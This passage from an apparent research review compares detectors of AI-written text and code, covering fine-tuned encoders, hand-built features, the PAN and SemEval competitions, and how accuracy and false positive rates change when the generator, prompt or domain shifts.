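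The encoders performed well, with RoBERTa's AUROC on HC3 staying between 0.976 and 0.993 for all five models. BERT reached 0.969 on Llama 2 and 0.917 on the smaller Qwen, which was the hardest model to detect overall. DistilBERT's AUROC fell by up to 0.085 from its result on ChatGPT's answers, while DeBERTa did slightly better on the new models than on ChatGPT. However, AUROC overstates how well some of these detectors would work in use. To catch 95% of the smaller Qwen's answers, BERT would have to wrongly flag a third of the human answers.

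On ELI5, where the domain changed as well, DeBERTa scored between 0.499 and 0.607. Its 0.500 on TinyLlama can't be explained by the new generator alone, because it did about as badly on the other models. It gave nearly all the texts, human or AI, scores close to 1, so tiny differences decided their order. ELECTRA, tested on questions from the same forum, scored between 0.910 and 0.968.

Baidya and colleagues describe this as a test of all their detectors, but the set-up and results cover only the five encoders, not the hand-built detectors. Their benchmark therefore shows that fine-tuned encoders can still work when the generator changes but the domain stays the same. It doesn't show whether XGBoost would have done better or worse.

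The researchers also trained probes on a frozen encoder, each with AI texts from one of the same five models, and tested each probe on all five. In the results they list for HC3, the SVM scored at least 0.976 on texts from the model it was trained on and between 0.818 and 0.941 on texts from the others. A random forest trained on Llama 2 texts fell to 0.755 on texts from the smaller Qwen. These scores are lower than most of the fine-tuned encoders' scores, but the comparison can't show whether freezing the encoder helps or hurts, because each probe had at most 200 AI texts to learn from and the fine-tuned encoders had about 18,000.

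Detectors trained on ChatGPT's texts lost the most AUROC on the two Qwen models, whose texts were closest to ChatGPT's in DeBERTa's vector space. Across the new models, a greater distance from ChatGPT tended to go with a smaller loss, with rank correlations between −0.30 and −0.44. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that nearby generators are harder to detect. It is still a good reason not to treat a large embedding distance as a warning that a detector will fail.

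Finally, they had the smaller Qwen rewrite 200 AI answers from each dataset, so the wording came partly from a model the detectors had not been trained on. They again tested only the encoders. A light rewrite made the answers easier to detect in nine of ten cases. For a heavier rewrite, they told the model to remove lists and formal transitions and to add small imperfections. This lowered RoBERTa's AUROC on HC3 from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857.

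### Rewrites by an unseen model

In *Hybrid Feature-Embedding Models for Robust AI Text Detection* (KONVENS 2025), Knudsen and Hardmeier used rewritten texts to compare the two kinds of detector and a combination of them. They trained the detectors on about 680,000 texts, half human and half from GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J and ChatGPT. They then had Llama-3-8B, whose output was not in the training data, rewrite 5,000 of the AI test texts in three ways. The first prompt asked for a rewrite in the model's own style, the second asked it to avoid detection, and the third also named typical AI traits, such as repetition and formality. They mixed each set of rewrites with 5,000 human texts from the original test set.

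The text detector was a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The main "feature-based" detector was an XGBoost model with 925 inputs, of which only about 40 were the usual hand-built measurements. Another 500 were weighted counts of words and word pairs, and 384 came from a sentence encoder. A simpler XGBoost model used only the 500 weighted counts. The hybrid fed all 925 inputs, along with a vector from a DistilBERT that had not been fine-tuned, into a small neural network.

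We used the published accuracy and recall to calculate how often each detector flagged human texts. Each cell below gives the share of AI texts caught, then the share of human texts flagged.

| Detector | Original AI texts | Rewritten in Llama's style | Told to avoid detection | Told which traits to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 99.7% / 3% | 79.1% / 4% | 86.4% / 3% | 84.2% / 3% |
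| Word counts, XGBoost | 89.7% / 18% | 63.2% / 19% | 81.5% / 19% | 78.8% / 19% |
| 925 inputs, XGBoost | 97.4% / 4% | 98.7% / 52% | 97.8% / 58% | 98.5% / 78% |
| Hybrid | 95.4% / 7% | 92.1% / 8% | 84.5% / 8% | 82.6% / 8% |

When only the generator changes, DistilBERT and the word-count model each flag the same share of human texts as before but miss more AI texts, as expected. On the plain rewrites, DistilBERT lost 21 percentage points of AI recall and the word-count model lost 27. The difference is not large, but DistilBERT started with higher recall and wrongly flagged far fewer human texts. Both models caught a larger share of Llama's texts when they were written to avoid detection.

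The large XGBoost model's poor accuracy on the rewrites is weak evidence against hand-built features, because the researchers probably computed or scaled its inputs incorrectly. Its false positive rate rises from 4% to between 52% and 78%. The change of generator can't explain this, since the human texts came from the same test set and the other detectors' rates hardly changed. The hybrid used the same 925 inputs without a similar rise.

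Knudsen and Hardmeier present the hybrid as the more robust detector because it lost less F1 and had higher precision on all three sets of rewrites, about 97% against DistilBERT's 96%. But the hybrid's published figures are consistent only if about three quarters of its test texts were AI-written, and a larger share of AI texts raises precision. (The hybrid's false positive rates in the table account for this.) On a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, its precision would be about 92%, below DistilBERT's. The hybrid caught many more of the plain rewrites than DistilBERT. On the two evasive sets, it caught slightly fewer AI texts and flagged more than twice as many human ones.

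Their feature averages show how a change of generator can mislead a hand-built rule. Burstiness, which they measured as the dispersion of word frequencies, averaged 3.6 for human texts and 4.7 for the AI texts in the training data, but only 2.9 for Llama's plain rewrites. A rule that treated high values as a sign of AI would rate the rewrites as more likely to be human than the human texts. The average depth of a sentence's grammatical tree hardly changed between generators, at 7.0 for the older ones and 6.9 for Llama, compared with 5.5 for human texts. Text length may explain some of the contrast between the two features, because Llama's rewrites contained far fewer common function words, which suggests that they were shorter. Length affects tree depth less because it is averaged per sentence.

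### The PAN competitions

In a benchmark, the same researchers build the detectors and choose the test. Blind competitions remove that advantage. In 2025, 24 teams submitted finished detectors to PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, and the organisers ran them on hidden texts without internet access. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

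The texts were essays, news articles and chunks of nineteenth-century fiction. The organisers had 14 language models write versions from summaries of human texts, and often prompted the models to imitate the original author's style. They kept texts from OpenAI's o1 models out of the training data and added unusual prompts to the test. A partner competition, ELOQUENT, supplied more texts, which its teams had designed to fool detectors. The final score averages five measures, including AUROC and F1, over the parts of the test.

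The overview describes the entries briefly, which is enough to sort most of them by the evidence they used.

| Evidence used | Places out of 24 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Text representations | 1, 3–7, 10, 11, 18, 21, 24 | 0.989 |
| Grammar graphs processed by a neural network | 2 | 0.929 |
| Hand-built features | 13, 14, 15, 20 | 0.901 |
| Predictability under a language model, alone or with style features | 17, 19, 22 | 0.891 |
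| Text representations with other features | 16, 23 | 0.891 |
| No description | 8, 9, 12 | 0.922 |

Text detectors took six of the first seven places. The hybrids did poorly. One joined DistilBERT's vector to five simple measurements, such as average word length and type-token ratio. It flagged 73% of human texts as AI-written and came 23rd. The 16th-place entry may also have been a hybrid, but its team described several systems, only one of which combined BERT vectors with word frequencies and a perplexity-based score.

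The advantage of text representations is less clear once the organisers' own baseline is included. This linear SVM used the frequencies of 1,000 words and short phrases and scored 0.922, while the text detectors in third to seventh place scored between 0.922 and 0.928. Word frequencies depend entirely on wording, but they are explicit counts, so they count as hand-built features under the definition used here. The baseline did about as well as or better than all but one of the fine-tuned models, and clearly better than the four teams' hand-built entries, the best of which scored 0.901.

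The exception was the winner, which scored 0.989. Macko's team fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as BERT. They also replaced characters in some training texts with lookalikes, as a cheating student might, and chose their final model by testing candidates on texts from 18 other detection datasets. Any of these steps could have improved transfer. The ranking compares whole systems that differ in training data, tuning and model size, so it can't isolate the effect of the features.

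The differences among text detectors were larger than the gap between text detectors and those using hand-built features. A fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, came last with 0.751. A fine-tuned RoBERTa in 21st place classified every human-written text as AI-generated. One of the hand-built entries, in 15th place, was trained on about half a million additional texts from other datasets, but these did not make up for what its features lacked.

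Validation scores were a poor guide to test scores. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025) fine-tuned a DeBERTa model that also learned to predict the genre of each text and the family of the model that wrote it. Its mean score fell from 0.9995 on the validation set to 0.924 on the test set. The word-frequency baseline fell from 0.978 (PAN, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*, 2025) to 0.922, though the organisers seem to have chosen its vocabulary from the validation set, which would inflate its score there. Binoculars, a perplexity-based method that needs no labelled training texts, fell only from 0.877 to 0.863, but it still scored lower on the test set than either trained detector.

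New models caused little of this decline. Bevendorff and colleagues found that the o1 texts were not particularly hard to detect, even for the word-frequency baseline, although the same kind of detector had struggled with o1 in their earlier work. They suggest that GPT-4.5 texts in the training data may have helped, or that 300 o1 texts may have been too few to reveal a problem.

The prompt is part of the generator, and familiar models with strange instructions were a much harder test of generator shift than the unfamiliar model with ordinary ones. Telling a model to write like a seven-year-old fooled most detectors in most cases, and it worked even better against the ten highest-ranked systems. Asking for an unusual word order also had some effect, while raising DeepSeek R1's temperature to 1.1 had little. The winning detector caught all the disguised texts except for 42% of those paraphrased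 by a program called DIPPER. DIPPER's output often degenerated into repeated punctuation or nonsense, so few people would submit it as their own writing.

The detectors also had an average false positive rate of 15% on ELOQUENT's 22 human texts. The organisers trace this to only two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models. Neither resembles the essays, news and fiction in the training data, so these errors come from a change of domain.

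*Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) describes PAN's repeat of the competition, again with models told to change their style. The second-placed team built its training set by selecting texts from three existing datasets. A DeBERTa detector trained on this set scored 0.882 on the test, and a ModernBERT detector scored 0.96. Calibrating ModernBERT's scores raised the result to 0.974. All three are text detectors, so these results don't show whether textual or numerical features work better. But switching from DeBERTa to ModernBERT changed the score by almost as much as the 2025 gap between the best text detector and the best entry with hand-built features.

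### Machine-generated code at SemEval-2026

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, included one in 2026 on detecting AI-written code. In its first subtask, detectors judged whether a person or a machine wrote each program. Teams trained their detectors on 500,000 solutions to algorithm problems in Python, C++ and Java. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) explains that the test paired both familiar and unfamiliar programming languages with both familiar and unfamiliar domains, such as research and production code.

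The first subtask of SemEval-2026 Task 13 mainly tests domain shift. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) lists unseen generators only under the second subtask, in which teams had to name the model family behind each program. In a master's thesis based on the first subtask, *Detecting Machine-Generated Code in Multiple Programming Languages and Domains*, Khamitov (2026) lists unseen generators among that subtask's difficulties too. Even if that is correct, the languages, domains and share of AI code all changed at the same time, so no result from the first subtask can isolate the effect of a new generator.

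The results are still useful because two studies tried both kinds of features on the same programs. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) describe the detector they entered, which was built mainly on the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in those comments. They chose these two features from about 30 candidates because AI-written code tends to contain long explanations. They also tried frozen vectors from three encoders pretrained on code. Khamitov compared a wider range, including fine-tuned encoders and features from syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of a program.

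The table gives macro F1. Humans wrote 77.7% of the 1,000 labelled test programs that the organisers released, so a detector that always answered "human" would score 0.44 on them.

| Detector | Study | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen GraphCodeBERT vectors | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.982 | 0.251 |
| Frozen CodeT5+ vectors | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.975 | 0.494 |
| Two comment features plus parsing errors | Yotkova and colleagues | 0.648 | 0.639 |
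| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | Khamitov | 0.988 | 0.403 |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | Khamitov | 0.988 | 0.243 |
| 53 to 58 hand-built statistics | Khamitov | 0.968 | 0.324–0.380 |
| Syntax-tree features | Khamitov | 0.963 | 0.314 |

The detector with comment features lost almost no performance, while the encoders scored below or barely above the trivial answer. But Khamitov's hand-built statistics and syntax-tree features collapsed as badly as the encoders, so being hand-built doesn't explain why the comment features kept working. The comment features were few, described a habit found in every programming language, and never fitted the training data closely. About 91% of the training programs are in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar, so a more flexible detector could learn layout cues that mean little in C# or JavaScript.

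Adding encoder vectors to the comment features brought no improvement, and the classifiers gave the vectors almost no weight. Two simple rules did help, raising the final score from 0.656 to 0.674 and placing the entry in the top 15%. One flags programs that contain a lot of plain prose. The other detects a line containing only the name of a programming language, which is left over from the formatting that chatbots put around code. The second rule worked because this artifact was still in the test data, and it would stop working as soon as developers cleaned up their models' output.

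*Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's text detector, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, fell from an F1 of 0.99 to 0.35. It caught 88% of the AI programs, but only 22% of the programs it flagged were AI. AI code made up almost exactly the same share of the labelled sample, so flagging programs at random would have been as precise. If the full test has the same mixture, the detector flagged about 89% of the human programs. These false positives again suggest that the cause was the change in the human code, not a new generator.

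Some of the lost accuracy came from the choice of threshold. Changing it raised the score of Khamitov's syntax-tree detector from 0.314 to 0.549 without any change to the detector's features. But Khamitov appears to have chosen the new threshold on the same 1,000 labelled programs used for testing. On the official hidden test, the tuned detector scored only 0.467.

Khamitov's best detector extracted the comments from each program and passed only those to a general-purpose sentence encoder. With a tuned threshold, it scored 0.671 on the labelled sample and 0.638 on the hidden test, while 23 hand-built measurements of layout and wording scored 0.580 on the sample. The detector combined a hand-made choice of input with a text representation, and it also did better than an encoder applied to the whole program. Adding syntax-tree features to CodeT5+ vectors, however, lowered the score on the labelled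 sample from 0.555 to 0.532.

Text detectors could still do well on this task. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned UniXcoder, another code encoder, while hiding variable names and randomly dropping tokens so that the model could not depend on them. They report a macro F1 of 0.993 on validation data and 0.845 on test data. The team that finished sixth of 81 scored 0.737, so if Chauhan and Nur's figure comes from the same official test, their detector was one of the best in the competition. How they trained it may have mattered more than using a text detector, since ordinary fine-tuning gave Khamitov only 0.403 with CodeBERT and 0.243 with ModernBERT.

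The clearest numbers for unseen code generators come from *AICD Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on a different task, naming the model family behind each program. Their average macro F1 was only 0.149 for generators in the training data and fell to 0.046 for new members of the same families. ModernBERT often misattributed programs from Google's Gemini to Gemma, another Google model. These scores show that what a detector learns about one model may be of little use even for that model's close relatives. They don't mean that the detectors would fail to tell AI code from human code, because naming a family requires the artifacts that distinguish one generator from another.

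## Experiments that test hand-built features on unseen generators

Benchmarks and competitions score whole detectors. With hand-built features, researchers can check individually whether each one still separates human from AI text when the generator changes. High accuracy on familiar data doesn't show that it will. In *A Lightweight Approach to Detection of AI-Generated Texts Using Stylometric Features*, for example, Aityan, Claster and colleagues (2025) classified 97% of essays correctly using 68 features. But they split one collection at random, so the test essays came from the same sources as the training essays.

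### Two features that stay useful across eight models

Shan and colleagues chose their 14 features from a pool of 26, dropping those that duplicated others or added almost nothing to accuracy. They computed the features for about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 AI texts, spread evenly over Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Eight open-weight models wrote the AI texts, each covering all five domains. The classifier was logistic regression, trained and tested on equal numbers of human and AI texts, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

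Accuracy was 91.7% with all eight models pooled. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each model and tested it on other texts from the same model.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.1% (7B) | 92.5% (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 97.8% (8B) | 95.4% (70B) |
| Gemma 3 | 98.2% (12B) | 98.1% (27B) |
| GPT-OSS | 98.8% (20B) | 79.5% (120B) |

In every family, the larger model was harder to detect, although the difference for Gemma was negligible. This fits Sadasivan and colleagues' assumption that better models write text closer to human text, at least as measured by these 14 features.

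The classifier had thousands of labelled texts from GPT-OSS 120B, so its 79.5% on that model is not a transfer failure. The result is closer to the overlap problem, which retraining can't solve, but part of the difficulty comes from mixing domains. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each domain, accuracy on GPT-OSS 120B ranged from 84% on scientific abstracts to 96% on stories. The features do separate this model's texts from human ones, but a single set of weights doesn't suit every kind of text.

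The texts contain more evidence than the 14 features capture. Shan and colleagues also ran EditLens, a neural detector that other researchers had trained, without training it further on their collection. At a false positive rate of 1%, its larger version caught 98.7% of the AI texts in a mixed sample, compared with 80.1% for the 14-feature detector, even though the 14-feature detector had trained on these generators.

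To measure each feature's importance, the researchers shuffled its values in the training data, retrained the classifier and recorded how far accuracy fell. They repeated this under 14 conditions: all texts together, each of the five domains, and each of the eight models. Lexical diversity, measured by the type-token ratio, ranked among the top five features in 13 conditions, and word entropy did so in 12. AI texts averaged about two standard deviations above human texts on lexical diversity and one above on entropy. The other features varied widely in importance across conditions. Burstiness, for example, ranked third for the pooled texts but contributed almost nothing for several models.

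Lexical diversity ranks among the five most important features in every condition except GPT-OSS 120B. Shuffling this feature lowered the classifier's accuracy by 41 percentage points on GPT-OSS 20B but had no effect on GPT-OSS 120B, where burstiness and entropy mattered most. A detector trained on the smaller model would therefore rely most on a feature that adds nothing to the others on the larger one. The study reports no test of a classifier trained on one of these models and applied to the other, so it is unknown how much accuracy the detector would lose.

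### What the leave-one-out results measure

Shan and colleagues left out one model at a time and evaluated the classifier on the remaining seven. This measures whether the ranking of the features changes when one model's texts are missing, but it gives no accuracy for an unseen generator.

The feature rankings changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, and entropy and lexical diversity stayed near the top in nearly every case. Leaving out one domain at a time gave a correlation of 0.83. Ten of the 14 features kept the same sign in all 13 runs, so a high value of a given feature pushed the score in the same direction every time. High lexical diversity, entropy and burstiness always pushed it towards "AI".

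These figures are less reassuring than they look, because any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven models, which almost guarantees similar rankings. The 14 separate conditions are a harder test because their training data overlap less, and the median correlation between their rankings was only 0.43. The ranking for GPT-OSS 120B was essentially uncorrelated with the others, with an average correlation of −0.08. Pooling seven models can also hide a reversed sign in one of them if the other six outweigh it.

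Logistic regression estimates what each feature adds once the others are known, so a coefficient's sign can differ from the direction of the simple difference in averages between human and AI text. Entropy rises when a text spreads its words evenly, and burstiness rises when a few words dominate, yet both have positive coefficients. This is possible only because each coefficient corrects for the other features. A detector that used burstiness alone might need the opposite rule.

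The researchers added two newer commercial models, Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with 2,500 texts from each. They again trained and tested on texts from the same model, and accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini and 78.6% for GPT. Lexical diversity ranked first for Gemini but fourth for GPT, behind the shares of consonants and vowels and a readability formula. Entropy, which had been prominent for the open models, was not in the top five for either.

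Another experiment in the same paper makes it doubtful that the lower accuracies mean newer models write more like people. Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 new texts with Llama 8B at each of three temperatures. At 0.7, the temperature used in the main experiment, accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 97.8% for the same model in the main experiment. They warn against comparing the two figures because the rerun used fewer prompts. But a classifier with 15 weights shouldn't lose 17 percentage points for lack of data when it still has well over a thousand training texts. Something else about the smaller experiments probably lowered their scores, and it may have lowered the scores for Gemini and GPT too.

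Temperature made little difference. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 79.5%, and lexical diversity remained the most important feature. Text length does not explain the importance of lexical diversity in the main experiment either. Removing the word and sentence counts lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, and lexical diversity still ranked first within each of four length bands.

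The paper comes closest to testing a new generator when it changes the instruction. The researchers had three of the models edit human texts instead of writing from scratch, then applied the classifier trained on fully generated text. It flagged only 32% of the documents in which editing had changed between 60% and 80% of the words. A lower rate is reasonable because much of the human author's content remained, but the direction of the features changed too. Instructions to add detail raised entropy by about half a standard deviation, while instructions to be concise lowered it by 0.6 standard deviations. Both effects follow from the change in length, so a user can reverse the direction of entropy, one of the two most stable features, by asking the same model for a shorter text.

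### Two detectors and three newer models

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* tests classifiers on unseen generators. Its researchers began with 38 features, selected 30 for each of two training collections, and kept the best classifier for each. One is an SVM trained on about 24,000 texts from the 2025 PAN competition. The other is a random forest trained on about 611,000 English texts from a competition at the COLING 2025 conference, which covered more domains and generators.

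They then collected texts from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released after both training collections were complete. The table gives the share of AI texts that each detector missed. The last row gives the share of human texts that each detector flagged on its own benchmark.

| Texts | Number | PAN detector | COLING detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, own benchmark | | 2.0% missed | 2.2% missed |
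| AI, GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% missed | 3.42% missed |
| AI, DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% missed | 3.51% missed |
| AI, Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% missed | 18.40% missed |
| Human, own benchmark | | 6% flagged | 74% flagged |

The PAN detector missed GPT-5.2 texts more than ten times as often as texts from the familiar generators, but it caught all but one of the Gemini texts. The COLING detector had trouble with Gemini but not with GPT-5.2. In this test, how hard a generator was to detect depended on which features the detector had learned to use, and training on 25 times as many texts did not remove the difficulty.

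The new test set contained no human texts, so a detector could achieve a low miss rate by calling nearly everything AI. The COLING detector comes close to doing that. In an error analysis of 10,000 texts from its own benchmark, it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts as AI. Its balanced accuracy there works out to 62%. The researchers report an F1 score of 0.80 for it, but a program that always answered "AI" would score 0.77 on the same mixture.

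If each detector flagged human texts on the new subjects as often as on its own benchmark, balanced accuracy on GPT-5.2 would be about 85% for the PAN detector and about 61% for the COLING detector. The PAN detector would score higher even though it misses nearly seven times as many of the AI texts. On Gemini, the COLING detector would reach 54%, barely better than guessing. The real false positive rates could be quite different, so a test like this needs human texts on the same subjects.

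The same weakness affects the study's tests across benchmarks. Models trained on COLING scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on PAN, while models trained on PAN scored between 0.67 and 0.77 on COLING. The researchers suggest that COLING's variety may have made the detectors trained on it more robust. But a detector that always answered "AI" would score about 0.78 on PAN's validation mixture, so most of the COLING-trained models' apparent success on PAN could come from the same bias.

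### Paragraphs, compression and short texts

The researchers examined the COLING detector's errors with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features that produced it. The number of paragraphs accounted for the largest difference between the detector's two kinds of error. Correctly identified AI texts had a median of one paragraph and correctly identified human texts had 17, but human texts wrongly flagged as AI also had a median of one. In effect, the detector recognised human texts mainly when they contained many line breaks.

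Paragraph count can therefore fail under both kinds of shift. Human texts will look like AI if a website strips their line breaks, and AI texts will look human if a new chatbot writes many short paragraphs. The AI texts that the detector missed averaged 13 paragraphs, compared with 5 for those it caught. The medians were much closer, at 3 and 1, so a minority of texts with many paragraphs accounts for most of the gap between the averages.

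The second most influential feature was the compression ratio, the size of a text after compression with gzip divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well and gets a low ratio. The detector had learned to associate low ratios with AI. The average was 0.54 for the AI texts it caught and 0.63 for the human texts it recognised. Here too the medians were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.52, so the feature hardly separates typical texts. The AI texts the detector missed had the highest average, 0.72.

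Text length is a simpler explanation for at least some of these high ratios than the unusual lexical variety or structure that the researchers propose. Very short texts get a "human" compression ratio whoever wrote them, because they have few repetitions to compress and a gzip file carries 18 bytes of fixed overhead. The most common length among the missed AI texts was only 14 words, or perhaps 80 characters, and at that length the overhead alone adds more than 0.2 to the ratio.

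Other features are also unreliable on short texts. A standard deviation of sentence lengths means little when there are only two sentences, and a 14-word text rarely repeats a word. The human texts wrongly flagged as AI averaged 221 words, with a most common length of 34, while those the detector recognised as human averaged 421. The researchers recommend not judging texts below a minimum length. This would prevent some errors but wouldn't eliminate the detector's bias, because most of the wrongly flagged texts were longer than 170 words.

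The PAN detector relied on different evidence, and its most important feature was the variety of parts of speech. This difference is consistent with the two detectors failing on different generators.

### Lexical diversity can change direction

Lexical diversity looked like the most dependable feature in the experiments by Shan and colleagues, and El Attar and colleagues also found measures of lexical richness more stable than most other features. The averages in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* suggest the opposite. They cover PAN, COLING and Ghostbuster, an older benchmark with essays, news and creative writing by GPT-3.5 and Claude. Each cell below gives the human average, then the AI average.

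| Feature | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
| Modal verbs, share of words | 1.5% / 0.9% | 1.2% / 1.4% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| Sentence-length variation | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| Flesch reading ease | 64 / 43 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 70 |
| Pronouns, share of words | 12.4% / 8.4% | 7.4% / 7.1% | 8.5% / 6.6% |

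AI texts have a higher type-token ratio than human texts in PAN, a lower one in COLING and the same one in Ghostbuster. A rule learned from PAN would therefore treat a high ratio as a sign of AI text, when in COLING it suggests human text. The AI texts are shorter on average in all three collections, which should raise their ratios, so length may explain part of the difference in PAN but not the reversal in COLING.

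A change in the human texts could cause such a reversal, but it's a less obvious explanation here because COLING's human texts come partly from Wikipedia, Reddit, arXiv and WikiHow, the same four sources that Shan and colleagues used. The generators and the design do differ, however. Shan and colleagues had each model write roughly the same number of texts in every domain. If a collection's AI texts come disproportionately from domains with a narrow vocabulary, their average will be lower than it would be with an even mix, and it can fall below the human average even when the AI texts in each domain are more varied than the human ones. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

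In all three collections, AI texts have more uniform sentence lengths, are harder to read by the Flesch formula and use fewer pronouns than human texts. Yet Shan and colleagues found that readability and sentence-level measures were among the features whose coefficients sometimes changed sign. The two studies seem to disagree about which features are stable partly because one compares averages and the other compares coefficients. A coefficient can change sign even when the difference in averages keeps its direction, because the coefficient also depends on the other features in the model.

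A fixed threshold can fail even when the direction of the difference is stable. Human texts score higher on reading ease than AI texts on average in both PAN and COLING, but the gap is 21 points in PAN and only 6 in COLING. AI texts in COLING average 72, which is higher than the average for human texts in PAN, so a cut-off chosen on PAN would class many of them as human.

Word entropy needs more caution than the type-token ratio. In the study's figures, it averages about 5.1 bits for PAN's texts, which are roughly 600 or 700 words long, and 5.9 for COLING's, which are less than half as long. Longer texts should have higher entropy, so the researchers may have computed it differently for the two collections. Within each collection, the difference between human and AI texts is small, much less than the full standard deviation that Shan and colleagues found. AI texts have slightly lower entropy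 in PAN and slightly higher entropy in COLING and Ghostbuster.

### Why high entropy can go with low perplexity

The high entropy that Shan and colleagues found can be consistent with the low perplexity that AI text tends to have. Although both are often described as measures of unpredictability, word entropy uses only the word counts within one document, whereas perplexity depends on word order and on what a reference model has learned from other texts.

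Consider this stock phrase:

> Thank you for your patience. We look forward to hearing from you soon.

The example has 13 words, and only "you" occurs twice. Its entropy is 3.55 bits, close to the maximum of 3.70 for 13 words, and its type-token ratio is 0.92. A language model would still give it very low perplexity, because these words appear in this order many times in the training data. Shuffling them into nonsense would raise the perplexity sharply but leave the entropy at 3.55 bits.

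A chatbot can vary its vocabulary while choosing a likely word at each step, so its text can have both high entropy and low perplexity. Evidence that one of these features transfers to a new generator is not evidence about the other.

A feature's name can obscure this distinction. One of the 38 features in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* is a "predictability score", which averages the negative logarithm of each word's frequency within the document. This is the formula for word entropy, so the score duplicates the study's entropy feature, apart from details such as whether "run" and "running" count as one word. It contains no information from a language model.

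### Features that describe how a text is organised

Besides word counts, hand-built features can include a language model's answers to fixed questions about a text, such as whether the narrator explains the moral. The hope is that these features will still work when a generator's common phrases change, since developers can easily train a model to use fewer em dashes but may find it harder to change how it plots a story.

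Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, tested the idea on fiction. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a language model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, the dataset has about 61,600 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

The questions also came from a language model, GPT-5.1. It first filled in a template for 600 stories, covering plot, characters, setting, time and other aspects. It then compared the six versions written from each prompt and proposed questions whose answers differed between them. The researchers merged duplicates, leaving 304 questions with fixed answer options. Gemini 3 Flash answered these for every story, and the researchers trained XGBoost to classify the stories from the answers. In a small check, Gemini's answers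 agreed with those of two human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

The researchers excluded style by removing 47 questions that depended on wording. The remaining 257 gave a macro F1 of 93.2 out of 100 on stories from new prompts. Some differences are easy to recognise. The narrator comments explicitly on the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones, and 79% of AI stories have no subplot, compared with 57% of human ones. AI stories usually convey emotion through physical sensations such as tight chests and cold sweat, while human authors are more willing to state that a character is afraid.

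Ordinary surface features did even better on the same stories. XGBoost with 144 measurements, including the frequencies of 100 function words such as "of" and "the", scored 99.8, and a fine-tuned ModernBERT scored 99.9. The argument for using the narrative questions therefore depends on how well they would keep working on new generators, and scores on familiar generators don't measure that.

The answers also let a classifier pick a story's source from the human author and the five models with 68.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Stories by GPT-5.4 use gossip to move the plot more often than the others, and tension rises least in those by Claude. These are generator-specific artifacts, even though they concern structure rather than wording. The surface features identified the source far more reliably, with a macro F1 of 99.6.

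Russell and colleagues also picked out 30 core features that separate people from AI in the same direction for all five models. These features alone scored 84.8, but the researchers chose and tested them on the same five models. The features may work less well on a sixth model, which might, for example, write subplots where these five tend not to.

In *SlopShape*, Madler (2026) repeated the study on company blogs. He collected 2,250 posts that 268 companies published before ChatGPT's release, then had the same five models write new versions from a summary of each post. The questions for fiction made little sense for blog posts, so he had language models develop new ones about purpose, argument, evidence and the role of the product. After he removed unreliable questions, 176 about structure and 27 about style remained.

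The structural features reached a macro F1 of 97.0 on posts from companies absent from the training data, and nine core features alone scored 90.1. AI posts tend to state their thesis before the first section, contrast a modern approach with an outdated one, and restate the thesis at the end. Despite the high F1, Madler's error counts show that the detector wrongly flagged 20 of 290 human posts, a false positive rate of about 7%, and missed 9 of 1,450 AI posts.

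Structural features identified the source of 68.6% of the blog posts, almost the same share as in fiction. But how easy each model was to recognise changed with the genre. Claude was the most distinctive of the five models in fiction but the least distinctive in blog posts, where Madler found no feature specific to it. A model's structural patterns thus depend on the genre, so a study of one genre may not show which patterns a detector will learn in another.

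### What "unseen" means in these two studies

Russell and colleagues' *StoryScope* and Madler's *SlopShape* both draw their training and test texts from the same five models, all released by April 2026, when *StoryScope* was published. Tests on new prompts and new companies are useful, but they don't show how the features perform on a new generator.

The two studies do test rewriting. Telling a model to revise its own text counts as a mild generator shift, because the prompt is part of the generator. Russell and colleagues had Gemini remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults from 278 of its stories, and the macro F1 of the narrative features fell from 95.5 to 93.9. Madler had all five models reword their own posts, which replaced 73% of the 13-word sequences on average, and the score of his structural features fell from 97.0 to 96.1.

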